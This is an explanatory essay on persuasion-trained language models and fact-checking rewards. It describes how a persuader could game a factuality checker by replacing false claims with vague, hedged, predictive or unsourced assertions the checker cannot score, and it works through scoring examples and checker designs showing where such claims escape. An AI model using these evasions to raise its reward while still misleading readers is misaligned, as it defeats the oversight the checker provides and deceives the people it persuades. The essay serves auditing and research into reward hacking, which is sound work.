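# Vague, hedged and unverifiable claims in persuasive text trained against fact-checking

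## Why a persuader might stop making checkable claims

Persuasion training adjusts a language model so that the text it writes moves readers further toward an assigned position, such as supporting a new tax or giving to a charity. A persuader is a model that developers have trained, or only prompted, to do this. In training, developers try to increase a measure of how much readers' beliefs change. Either people state how much they agree with something before and after reading, or a second model predicts how much their agreement would change.

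Nothing in such a number favours true statements over false ones. A developer who wants truth as well as persuasion can add a second training signal, the factuality reward. A checker, usually a language model with web search, extracts the claims from the persuader's text and compares them with evidence. Supported claims raise the score and false ones lower it (the lowering part is the factuality penalty). In the simplest arrangement the two signals just add up:

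R = P + λF

where P is the change of belief, F is the checker's score, and λ is a weight that the developer picks.

F depends only on scorable claims, which are those the checker extracts and can rate. A persuader can therefore raise F by replacing a false statement with either a true one or one the checker cannot rate, such as a forecast for 2040 or an appeal to what "experts increasingly agree" on. Unscorable claims may be vague (the words leave open which facts would make them true), hedged (the speaker partly takes them back) or unverifiable (no available evidence could settle them), but they can still persuade. The persuader has drifted if training on a factuality reward makes unscorable claims a larger share of what it asserts.

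### Paying for belief change

Recent work on persuasion training often uses simulated readers, which can react to far more messages than volunteers could. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes persuaders trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the reader in all of the about 2,700 training instances. The gains carried over to readers from two other model families, so the persuaders had presumably learned something more general than the quirks of one reader.

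Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, reward the persuader at every turn of a conversation, which gives a much denser signal than one verdict at the end. They compute the reward from three measures of belief, taken directly from the output probabilities of a simulated persuadee. These measures would show the same change in belief even if the persuader had invented the claim that caused it. A factuality reward is supposed to fill that gap.

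### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

The main evidence that this gap matters comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a preprint of July 2025 that *Science* published later that year as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They ran three experiments with UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked for between 2 and 10 turns with one of 19 language models that argued for that stance, and rated their agreement again. The stances covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between the two groups, in percentage points. (The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once; Hackenburg and colleagues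 put the number of unique individuals at 42,357.)

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Some were instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive was the information prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The relationship is less certain than this narrow interval suggests, since there were only eight prompts to compare. The correlation was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

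Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the conditions that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. Under the other prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged under 10 claims per conversation, and 78% of its claims were accurate. Under the information prompt, it averaged over 25, and 62% were accurate. On those averages, the information prompt roughly doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation, from under 8 to over 15, and multiplied the number of inaccurate ones by four or more.

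One of two forms of persuasion training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o that predicts belief change, on 56,283 conversations, and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points, added 1.15 claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The other form, fine-tuning the models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive dialogues, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not detectably change persuasion. Only the form that selected for belief change lowered accuracy, and it selected fairly weakly, since it only chose among replies the persuader would have produced anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the persuader itself and could select for belief change much more strongly.

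The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their combination of model, prompt and training. These moved people 15.9 points, against 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 checkable claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. (The manuscript that *Science* accepted revises the figures for the 500 conversations to 22.5 claims and 30.0%.) That is six to seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. Anyone planning to deploy a persuader has an obvious motive to penalise false claims.

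### Does accuracy have to cost persuasion?

False claims may persuade because they are false, since an invented statistic can be as striking as its inventor likes. Penalizing them would then remove a means of persuasion. If they are instead a byproduct of saying a lot, a penalty might barely reduce persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims help persuade people or are only a byproduct of trying to persuade them. In one arm of their second experiment, they explicitly told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information prompt. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157). Across the other conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after accounting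 for the total number of claims. The researchers interpreted these results as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct.

The result is weak evidence, mostly because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed what the model did. In a conversation with 20 claims, a difference of 2.51 points is half a claim. If a false claim persuaded twice as well as a true one, the arm would have gained about 0.15 points. The experiment could not have detected an effect that small, because the arm's margin of error, worked back from the p-value, is about one point in either direction. The result does count against the idea that telling a model to lie makes it a much better persuader, at least for this model and this prompt.

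Even if the byproduct account is right, removing false claims may still make a persuader less persuasive, because persuasion was associated with the number of claims. At 0.30 points per claim, deleting the false claims from one of the most persuasive conversations without replacing them would remove around 2 of its 15.9 points. This estimate is rough, since the slope is an association across prompts and may not be the effect of adding or deleting one claim. True claims could replace the false ones, but there may not be enough of them. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that models which pack in more and more information eventually run out of reliably accurate facts and start to produce weaker material. If so, a persuader under a factuality penalty would eventually have to say less or find some other filler, and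 claims that can't be scored are the obvious candidate.

Experiments with newer models show the same incentive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some AI persuaders to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, but the messages were also shorter and slower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with its audience's sense that it had lied or made things up. If readers don't penalize false claims, the incentive to be accurate has to come from training or prompting.

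That pressure seems to reduce persuasion more when the assigned position is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Without any instruction about accuracy, it raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance, but it raised belief by only 4.6. Part of that loss came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. Where it did argue as told, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the instruction, and Costello and colleagues attribute this remaining effect to paltering, which means misleading people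 with true statements.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) hints at the same thing, though more weakly. AI persuaders in the study were more successful when they argued for the truth (81% versus 71%). The analysis was exploratory, and the gap was wide on participants' first trials but close to zero on their last.

A persuader with the facts on its side may lose little from a factuality penalty. One that must argue for something false, or for a contested policy with limited good evidence, probably loses more, and it gains the most from claims the checker can't score. However, Costello and colleagues only gave their model an instruction. The checker didn't score the model's output, so the model couldn't learn what the checker misses, as it could if it were trained on a factuality reward.

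### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in the everyday sense, means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a stricter definition. Take a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is what the training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

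J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average total reward that a way of behaving earns. In words, the proxy prefers the behaviour that is actually worse.

In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. Intuitively, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as they matter less combined than any single thing it counts.

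A factuality reward is a proxy of the same kind. The true goal is that readers don't end up misled, but sentences the checker can't rate don't affect the reward. Missing a trivial aside does little harm, but if the checker misses the sentences that do the persuading, a text can score well and still mislead readers. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a system may behave in any way, including at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. This doesn't mean that training will exploit the proxy. A proxy counts as hackable if some change in behavior would raise it while lowering the true reward, and a training run may never find that change.

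In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, however, the pressure to persuade increased the number of checkable claims. If precise claims persuade better than vague ones, the P term in the formula works against drift toward vagueness, while the F term favors it. The net effect depends on λ and on how much persuasiveness the persuader loses by being vague.

### One claim in three versions

Suppose a town cut its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and police records show that road injuries fell by 8% over the next two years. A persuader that argues for lower limits elsewhere might write any of these:

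| Version | Sentence | Effect on the checker's score | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and precise | "After the town cut its limit to 20, road injuries fell by 40% in two years." | Lowers it | The drop was huge |
| True and precise | "After the town cut its limit to 20, road injuries fell by 8% in two years." | Raises it | The drop was modest |
| Vague | "Towns that slow their traffic see a dramatic difference in safety." | None, if the checker skips the sentence or cannot rate it | The drop is large, somewhere |

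Replacing the first sentence with the second makes the text more truthful. Replacing it with the third removes a made-up statistic, which helps somewhat because readers can no longer repeat the 40% figure. But they may still come away with much the same belief about speed limits as if they had read the statistic.

The first question about any persuader trained this way is therefore whether the penalty has made it more truthful or only less checkable. Its accuracy alone can't show which. If a message makes ten scorable claims and three are false, its claim-level accuracy, the share of scored claims that the checker rates true, is 70%. Correcting the three false claims raises accuracy to 100%, but so does making them too vague to score, because the seven claims still scored are all true. The two cases differ in the scorable share, the proportion of all the message's assertions that the checker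 can score, which stays at 100% when the false claims are corrected and drops to 70% when they are made vague.

It is also unclear what an accuracy figure means when the persuader's own wording determines which sentences, and even which conversations, are counted. Hackenburg and colleagues left conversations with no checkable claims out of their accuracy estimates, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a later experiment, reuses their procedure and does the same. This is sensible in a survey experiment, where no model has trained against the checker. But if a training loop used the same rule, a persuader could keep its average accuracy high by making no checkable claims in conversations where the facts are against it.

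## How a fact-checking reward turns a message into a score

Most checkers score a message in roughly the same way. They split the text into claims, keep those they judge checkable, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, give each claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a single number. If a claim can't be scored, the checker can drop it, count it as unsupported, or give it a middling rating, and the persuader's reward depends heavily on which it does.

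Researchers designed most of these checkers to find errors in long answers to factual questions. In a short biography, for example, nearly every sentence states something a reader could look up. A persuasive message mixes such sentences with forecasts, opinions and generalities.

### Which sentences become claims

Two early designs try to check everything. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into "atomic" facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compares them with a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) uses Google Search instead. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references, then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check.

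Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that both designs assume every claim is verifiable. They saw SAFE extract claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "All My Sons has key themes". A web search can't verify the first, and the second is too vague to be worth checking. When the checker finds no support for such claims, the score can fall even though the text contains no error. This is unfair to a model asked for advice or a story, but it means that a model trained to persuade can also lose points for vague sentences.

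VeriScore, the checker that Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it in the real world. It ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, keeps this definition and adds that the claim should be verifiable against reliable outside sources.

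The filter keeps far more claims from some kinds of text than from others. In text written by GPT-4, VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction book passages and 0.03 in stories. Three human raters also compared its claim lists with SAFE's, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce, and SAFE ran without its relevance check to save time and money. The comparison shows that VeriScore is good at leaving out unverifiable content. Whether a score should ignore that content may depend on whether the text is, for example, an encyclopedia entry or a campaign message.

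Later work mostly follows VeriScore in selecting verifiable claims before checking them. Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) is part of a line of research that treats claim extraction as a separate problem. *ElementCheck* (2026) starts from verifiable sentences. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, first extracts everything that might be verifiable and then filters it. The filter keeps only claims that stand alone, make a single assertion, preserve the original meaning, and are specific enough for someone else to verify, a requirement designed to exclude vague claims.

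Extraction is also noisy. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. When two of the researchers independently labelled 300 extracted claims, both judged that 24 were not claims. A borderline sentence may therefore yield a claim in one run but not in the next, so a persuader in training can receive different rewards for the same text.

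### Making a claim readable on its own

A claim such as "It halved accidents there" is hard to check with a search engine until "it" and "there" are replaced with what they refer to. FActScore skips this step, and Song and colleagues found that it extracted claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the person. SAFE fills in missing references after extracting the claims. VeriScore fills them in during extraction by giving the extractor up to three sentences before the current one and one sentence after it.

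A checker can replace a pronoun with the name it refers to, because the name is somewhere in the text. It can't clarify "cities like ours have seen real benefits" in the same way if the message never says which cities or which benefits. The checker can leave the claim vague, and will then probably drop it or fail to find evidence, or it can guess a specific meaning and rate a claim that the persuader never made. *NewsBench* prohibits guessing by requiring that extraction add nothing to the original. It also gives the verifier the full response, the prompt and the date, so the verifier still has some context for each extracted claim.

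### Evidence and verdicts

VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and collects the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. A language model then compares the claim with these results. It should rate the claim as supported only if they support every part of it and contradict none.

Song and colleagues had human annotators judge 320 claims, originally with three possible verdicts. The annotators found 176 claims supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". The search results neither supported nor contradicted 94% of the claims in this merged group.

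A penalty on unsupported claims therefore falls mostly on claims that the checker couldn't confirm, some of which are true. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, among claims that both annotators labeled the same way, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The score also depends on the source of evidence. When the researchers checked biographical claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that gave long answers.

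A system like this can treat an unscorable claim in two ways. If the extractor classifies it as opinion or generality, the claim is dropped and doesn't lower the score. If it looks enough like a fact to be extracted, the search step doesn't confirm it, and it lowers the score as much as a false claim would. Song and colleagues report an example of the second outcome, in which annotators couldn't verify a claim that a certain journal had published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019 because it didn't specify which review. A precise statistic with no source will usually be penalised in the same way, since it has the form of a verifiable claim.

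*EAVer* (2026), a more recent design, lets the checker decide how to proceed. It groups related claims, searches for evidence only on those it isn't confident about, and stores that evidence for reuse. But it still labels claims only as supported or unsupported. The paper tests the checker's extraction against a reference list of factual claims, penalising both missed claims and claims not on the list. If the list leaves out vague assertions, a checker tuned to do well on this test would learn to leave them out too.

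| Checker | What it extracts | What it does with an unscorable claim |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Everything | Checks it, so it can count as unsupported |
| SAFE | Everything, less what it judges irrelevant | Checks it, unless the relevance step removes it |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims | Drops it if the extractor notices, otherwise usually counts it as unsupported |
| *NewsBench* | Potentially verifiable claims, then filtered | Drops it if it is not specific enough |
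| Hackenburg and colleagues | "Fact-checkable" claims, with no definition | Drops it or rates it from 0 to 100 |

### From verdicts to a number

Let T be the number of claims that the checker extracts from a message, and S the number it rates as supported. Precision is the share that are supported:

P = S / T

Precision is one form of claim-level accuracy. It takes no account of how much a message says, so one safe fact scores as well as fifty. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a measure of quantity, called recall at K:

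R_K = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of supported claims at which a message gets full marks for quantity. The combined score, F1 at K, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K) if S > 0, and 0 if S = 0

For a message with no more than K supported claims, the score simplifies to 2S / (T + K). A supported claim adds two to the numerator and one to the denominator. An unsupported claim adds one to the denominator only. A claim that the checker drops adds nothing to either. So replacing a false claim with a vague one that the checker drops raises the score, but replacing it with a true one raises the score more. Once a message has more than K supported claims, recall stays at 1, so extra true claims can raise the score only by raising precision.

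The choice of K is partly arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the checker extracts from the responses of all the models they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models, and with it the median, could shift F1 at K by more than 0.1 for the same responses. If a developer kept recalculating K from the persuader's messages during training, and those messages became vaguer, K would fall along with the number of claims, and the score would reflect only part of the change. *Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids a fixed K by measuring recall against a set of relevant facts retrieved for each question.

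### A message with no scorable claims

If T is zero, precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a value. F1 at K avoids the problem by returning 0 whenever S is 0. A message with ten false claims and no true ones also scores 0, so becoming vague can raise a persuader's score only if the message includes at least one true claim. With K at 8, a message with one true claim and nine false ones scores 2/18, or 0.11. If the nine false claims are made vague enough to be dropped, the score rises to 2/9, or 0.22.

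For precision, a message with no scorable claims is usually either given a zero or left out of the average. A model trained with FAITH, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested, gave such short answers to one set of factual instructions that they averaged 0.1 claims each. Its average precision was 0.101 when empty answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out, which implies that only about one answer in eight contained any claims. The model had become terse rather than vague, but the choice would have the same effect on the score of a persuader that filled its messages with unscorable claims.

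Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use VeriScore as a live training reward. The original program took around two minutes to check one response, which is far too slow when a model produces thousands of them, so they ran the steps in parallel and got it below five seconds. A response in the right format earns

R = S / (T + 1) + a·log(1 + S) + b·Q

where a and b are weights, and Q is 1 if a language model prefers the response to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero. It also makes the number of claims matter a little, as Amatya and colleagues point out, because one supported claim out of one now earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9. With no scorable claims, the first two terms are both zero and only Q can earn anything.

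Training then favours responses that score above the average for their prompt. A draft that happens to replace a false claim with something the checker drops will score higher than an otherwise equal draft, so even an imperfect evasion can be rewarded.

### Checking half a million claims

In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, for example, GPT-4o read 668,823 messages and extracted 466,769 claims, or about 0.7 per message. At least 202,000 messages, or 30%, therefore yielded none. Many of those may have been questions or pleasantries, but the counts don't separate these from paragraphs of vague assertions.

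The extraction prompt, which the study's supplement prints in full, instructs GPT-4o to extract all "fact-checkable" claims but doesn't define the term. It makes one exclusion: "Statements that are very obvious or extremely common knowledge do not count". The prompt leaves every other decision to GPT-4o, including whether to extract a forecast or a remark about what experts think.

The prompt is much more explicit about wording. Each claim should keep its country, time period, any source, and any qualification that affects its meaning, without phrases such as "the proposal" that are unclear outside the conversation. Keeping qualifications is fair to the speaker, but it also means that the verdict applies to the hedged claim. For example, "Some experts say the policy will reduce asthma" is true if a few experts say so, even if the policy has no effect on asthma.

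The search-enabled rater gave each claim a number from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with sources and a short explanation. Its prompt has no "cannot verify" option, so the rater must give a number even to a claim that nobody could check, with no guidance on what that number should be. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if its rating was above 50, so uncheckable claims would all count as inaccurate if the rater gave them 50, but as accurate if it gave them 55. They also reported average ratings, which don't depend on this cutoff, and found similar results (the mean rating was 77).

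To validate the pipeline, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages. The fact-checkers' counts of checkable claims correlated with GPT-4o's at r = 0.87, and their accuracy ratings, averaged within each message, correlated with the model's at r = 0.84. This is good evidence that the model can distinguish messages with many checkable claims from those with few, and accurate messages from inaccurate ones.

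The correlation is weaker evidence about the absolute numbers, because it would have been perfect even if GPT-4o had found exactly half of the claims that the humans found in every message. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims and from low to high accuracy, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. All the messages came from one version of GPT-4o, which had not been trained against a fact-checker. Both the human fact-checkers and the model counted only checkable claims and not other assertions, so the validation provides no evidence about the scorable share.

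To calculate a model's accuracy, the researchers left out conversations with no claims and averaged the rest with equal weight. A conversation with one true claim and twenty vague assertions therefore scores 100% and counts as much as one with 25 checked claims.

### Ten assertions for a congestion charge

Suppose a persuader writes the following message in favour of a charge for driving into a city centre. The city and all the facts about it are invented.

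| | Assertion | If someone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council plans to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the centre. | True |
| 2 | Buses in the centre averaged 7 miles an hour last year. | True |
| 3 | Disabled drivers with a permit will not pay. | True |
| 4 | The council has voted to spend the income on buses. | True |
| 5 | Two thirds of residents support the charge. | False: the only poll found 48% |
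| 6 | Experts increasingly agree that charges like this work. | Cannot be scored |
| 7 | By 2040 our air will be among the cleanest in the country. | Cannot be scored |
| 8 | Had we acted ten years ago, many children would have been spared asthma. | Cannot be scored |
| 9 | Shops tend to do well when the traffic goes. | Cannot be scored |
| 10 | A charge is the fairest way to share the road. | Cannot be scored |

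A checker that drops the last five assertions extracts five claims and finds support for four, so precision is 80%. A checker that extracts all ten and counts any it can't confirm as unsupported also finds support for four, so precision is 40%. Neither checker gets a fact wrong. With K at 8, the gap in F1 is smaller, 0.62 against 0.44, because recall is the same for both.

The persuader could replace the false claim about public support with "48% of residents support the charge", or with "People are coming round to the idea", which the checker can't score.

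| Score | As written | False claim made vague | False claim corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, drop | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, count as unsupported | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| F1 at K = 8, drop | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| F1 at K = 8, count as unsupported | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Precision under the "drop" policy rewards vagueness and correction equally, but correction requires the persuader to admit the awkward 48% figure. The "count as unsupported" policy rewards only the correction. However, it treats the fifth unscorable assertion, an opinion about fairness that any honest campaigner might express, the same as the invented poll result. The persuader could raise its precision from 40% to 44% by deleting that opinion and leaving the false poll in place.

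A rater that scores claims from 0 to 100 falls between the two. If it gives the true claims 100, the false one 0 and the unscorable ones 50, the original message averages 65, and making the false claim vague raises the average to 70. But if the developer counts only claims scored above 50 as accurate, the original message is rated 40% accurate when the unscorable claims get 50, and 90% accurate when they get 55.

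## Sorting the claims a checker cannot score

The message about the congestion charge contained five assertions that no checker could score, for several different reasons. A checker would have to wait until 2040 to test a forecast for that year, and would have to decide what fairness requires before judging whether a charge is "the fairest way to share the road". An auditor who groups these claims together can measure drift, but can't tell which kind of claim the persuader has switched to or whether an honest campaigner would have said the same thing.

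It helps to record the type of each assertion and what the checker did with it. The type depends on the claim and the available evidence, so it stays the same when a developer switches checkers. Whether the claim can be scored can change. For example, VeriScore drops sentences that SAFE would extract and search for.

### Vague, general, ambiguous, hedged, unverifiable, false

People often confuse these six properties. The examples below are about the town where road injuries fell by 8% after it cut its speed limit.

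| Property | Question for the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Could people who knew all the facts still disagree about whether the words fit? | "Injuries fell dramatically." |
| General | Would many different facts make it true, with a clear line between those that would and those that wouldn't? | "Injuries fell by at least 5%." |
| Ambiguous | Do the words have two or more distinct meanings? | "The average journey takes two minutes longer." (The mean or the median?) |
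| Hedged | Has the writer weakened their commitment to it? | "Injuries may have fallen by 8%." |
| Unverifiable | Is there no available evidence that would settle it? | "The mayor made up her mind while stuck in traffic." |
| False | Do the facts contradict it? | "Injuries fell by 40%." |

A claim can have several of these properties at once. "Injuries soared" is vague but still false, because no reasonable meaning of "soared" fits an 8% fall. The sentence about the mayor is fairly precise, and it may be true. An ambiguous claim is often easy to score once the checker picks a meaning, but readers may have understood it differently.

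Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, argued that all language is vague, even a word like "metre", since the marks on the rod that defined it were patches rather than points. An auditor who asked only whether a claim is vague would therefore always have to answer yes. It is more useful to ask whether the facts fall in what Russell called the "penumbra", the area where it is questionable whether a word applies. A checker could rate "injuries fell dramatically" as true if they fell by 60% and false if they fell by 0.1%, but at 8% people could reasonably disagree.

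Russell also explains why vague claims are safer to make. The belief that a man is tall is more likely to be right than the belief that his height is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in, because more possible facts would verify the first belief.

Suppose a persuader is writing about a town whose injury figures it has never seen, and the true change is equally likely to be anything from a 10% rise to a 40% fall. "Injuries fell by between 5% and 10%" has a 10% chance of being true. "Injuries fell by at least 5%" has a 70% chance, and "injuries fell" has an 80% chance. "Injuries fell dramatically" has no definite chance, because it depends on what the rater counts as dramatic. The chance is 60% if a 10% fall is enough, but only 20% if it takes a 30% fall.

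The claims with definite odds are general rather than vague. Russell distinguishes the two properties early in his paper. "This is a man" is general because it would be true of Brown, Jones or Robinson, and it is vague only because of borderline cases such as prehistoric specimens. But he later defines a representation as vague if it could stand for any of several things, like a photograph so smudged that it might show Brown, Jones or Robinson. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected that this definition conflates the two properties. *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* tries to answer his objection.

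Whoever is right about Russell, an auditor should distinguish vague claims from general ones. A checker can rate "injuries fell", so a persuader that writes this instead of giving the 8% figure has become less informative but hasn't drifted into claims that can't be scored. Russell points out in *Analysis of Mind* that the truth of a vague belief is less valuable because the belief doesn't distinguish between occurrences that may differ in important ways. A council deciding whether to pay for new speed signs would want to know whether to expect a fall of 8% or 40%.

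### Two kinds of hedge

In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) treats truth as a matter of degree and defines hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His list includes "sort of", "roughly", "technically" and "strictly speaking". He estimates that an American man of 5 ft 7 in is tall to degree 0.3 and very tall to degree 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

As the second figure shows, a hedge in this sense can make a claim harder to satisfy, and "sort of" can make one either easier or harder to satisfy. Lakoff judges "a penguin is sort of a bird" to be true or close to true, but "a robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin simply is one. Counting the words in a text that appear on such a list is therefore a poor way to measure how cautious the text is.

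The paper only briefly mentions hedging as weakened commitment, the sense that matters more under a factuality reward. George Lakoff credits Robin Lakoff with observing that some phrases soften the act of asserting, as in "I suppose that Harry is coming". Unlike "roughly", which changes the claim itself, "I suppose" changes how firmly the writer makes it.

A checker can rate "Injuries fell by roughly 8%" almost as easily as the same claim without "roughly", because it would be true if injuries fell by 7.6% and false if they fell by 40%. "Lower limits may cut injuries by 40%" is much harder to score because it is compatible with nearly any result, including an 8% fall in the only town with records.

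### Six types of claim

An auditor can sort most of the claims that a checker misses into six types.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed generality | A claim about people, places or research in general, with no named source, number or case to check | "Experts increasingly agree that charges like this work." |
| Statistic without a source | A number that the writer presents as a measurement without saying who measured it | "Shops on car-free streets take 17% more." |
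| Prediction | A claim about something that hasn't happened yet | "By 2040 our air will be among the cleanest in the country." |
| Counterfactual | A claim about what would have happened if something had been different | "Without the charge, traffic would have doubled." |
| Claim about motives or private facts | A claim about what someone thinks, intends or did out of public view | "The shopkeepers who oppose this privately admit that it will help them." |
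| Evaluative claim posing as fact | A value judgement with the grammar of a factual statement | "This is a tax on the poor." |

Each type has honest uses, and each can escape the checker during selection, search or the verdict.

The sentence about experts contains two claims, one about experts and one about charges. A checker that keeps only specific claims will drop the sentence during selection. Another may extract it and rate it as supported after finding only a few favourable quotations. Neither checker tests whether charges work, which is what a reader is likely to remember. "Shops tend to do well when the traffic goes" is the same type of claim without the experts. These sentences are legitimate if there is a documented consensus behind them, as there is for "doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer", or if the message then gives the evidence. The auditor can try to find out who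 the experts are, and if a survey or an official review turns up, a checker can score the claim about them.

A statistic without a source usually becomes hard to check at the search step, when no page confirms or contradicts the number. VeriScore would penalise it, but a checker that drops inconclusive claims or gives them a middling rating leaves some advantage in inventing statistics. Leaving out a source is often innocent, because people rarely cite sources in conversation, and a census figure is just as accurate without a footnote.

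The extractor can drop predictions during selection if it looks only for events and states that already exist. If it keeps them, the search finds other people's forecasts, which the checker may wrongly count as confirmation. Campaigners for a charge that doesn't exist yet can't avoid predictions, since all its benefits are in the future. A good prediction gives a date, a quantity and a reason. "Traffic in the centre will be 10% lower by the end of 2028" can't be verified today, but someone can score it in 2029. The claim about 2040 may never be scorable, because "among the cleanest" is also vague.

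A counterfactual can't be observed because it describes an event that never took place. Evidence may still exist, such as earlier trends or data from similar cities without a charge. Ordinary causal claims also depend on counterfactuals. "The charge cut traffic by 15%" implies that traffic would have been higher without the charge. If a checker finds that traffic fell by 15% after the charge began, it may rate the whole claim as supported, even though a rise in petrol prices could explain the fall. The error then occurs at the verdict step, not during selection or search. Honest policy evaluation requires counterfactuals, so the auditor should treat one as scorable if a published study makes the right comparison.

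Claims about motives and private facts usually fail at the search step because there is nothing to find. They are legitimate when the writer sticks to the public record. "The mayor only wants the money" is about a motive, whereas "the mayor told the council that the budget depended on the charge" is about a statement that a checker can look up. "I grew up beside that road" is a private fact that a search is unlikely to settle if a person writes it, but it is false if a language model does. The auditor knows it is false, but a checker given only the text may not detect it.

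A checker will tend to drop an evaluative claim as opinion. In Lakoff's example, a member of the New Left who calls Nixon a murderer and a Republican who denies it may agree completely about what Nixon did, but disagree about which criteria matter for calling someone a murderer. Similarly, two people could agree on what every household would pay and still argue about whether the charge is "a tax on the poor". But that phrase also suggests a checkable claim, that poorer households would pay a larger share of their income, which the auditor should list separately. Value judgements are normal in campaigning, and deserve suspicion mainly when they replace factual claims that the checker would have rated false.

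### What professional fact-checkers leave out

Professional fact-checkers also skip much of this material. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, says its journalists choose statements to check partly by asking whether each is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable". They don't check opinions, and they allow for hyperbole in political speech. A report on PolitiFact's work by WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, also excludes predictions, on the grounds that fact-checking is by nature about facts.

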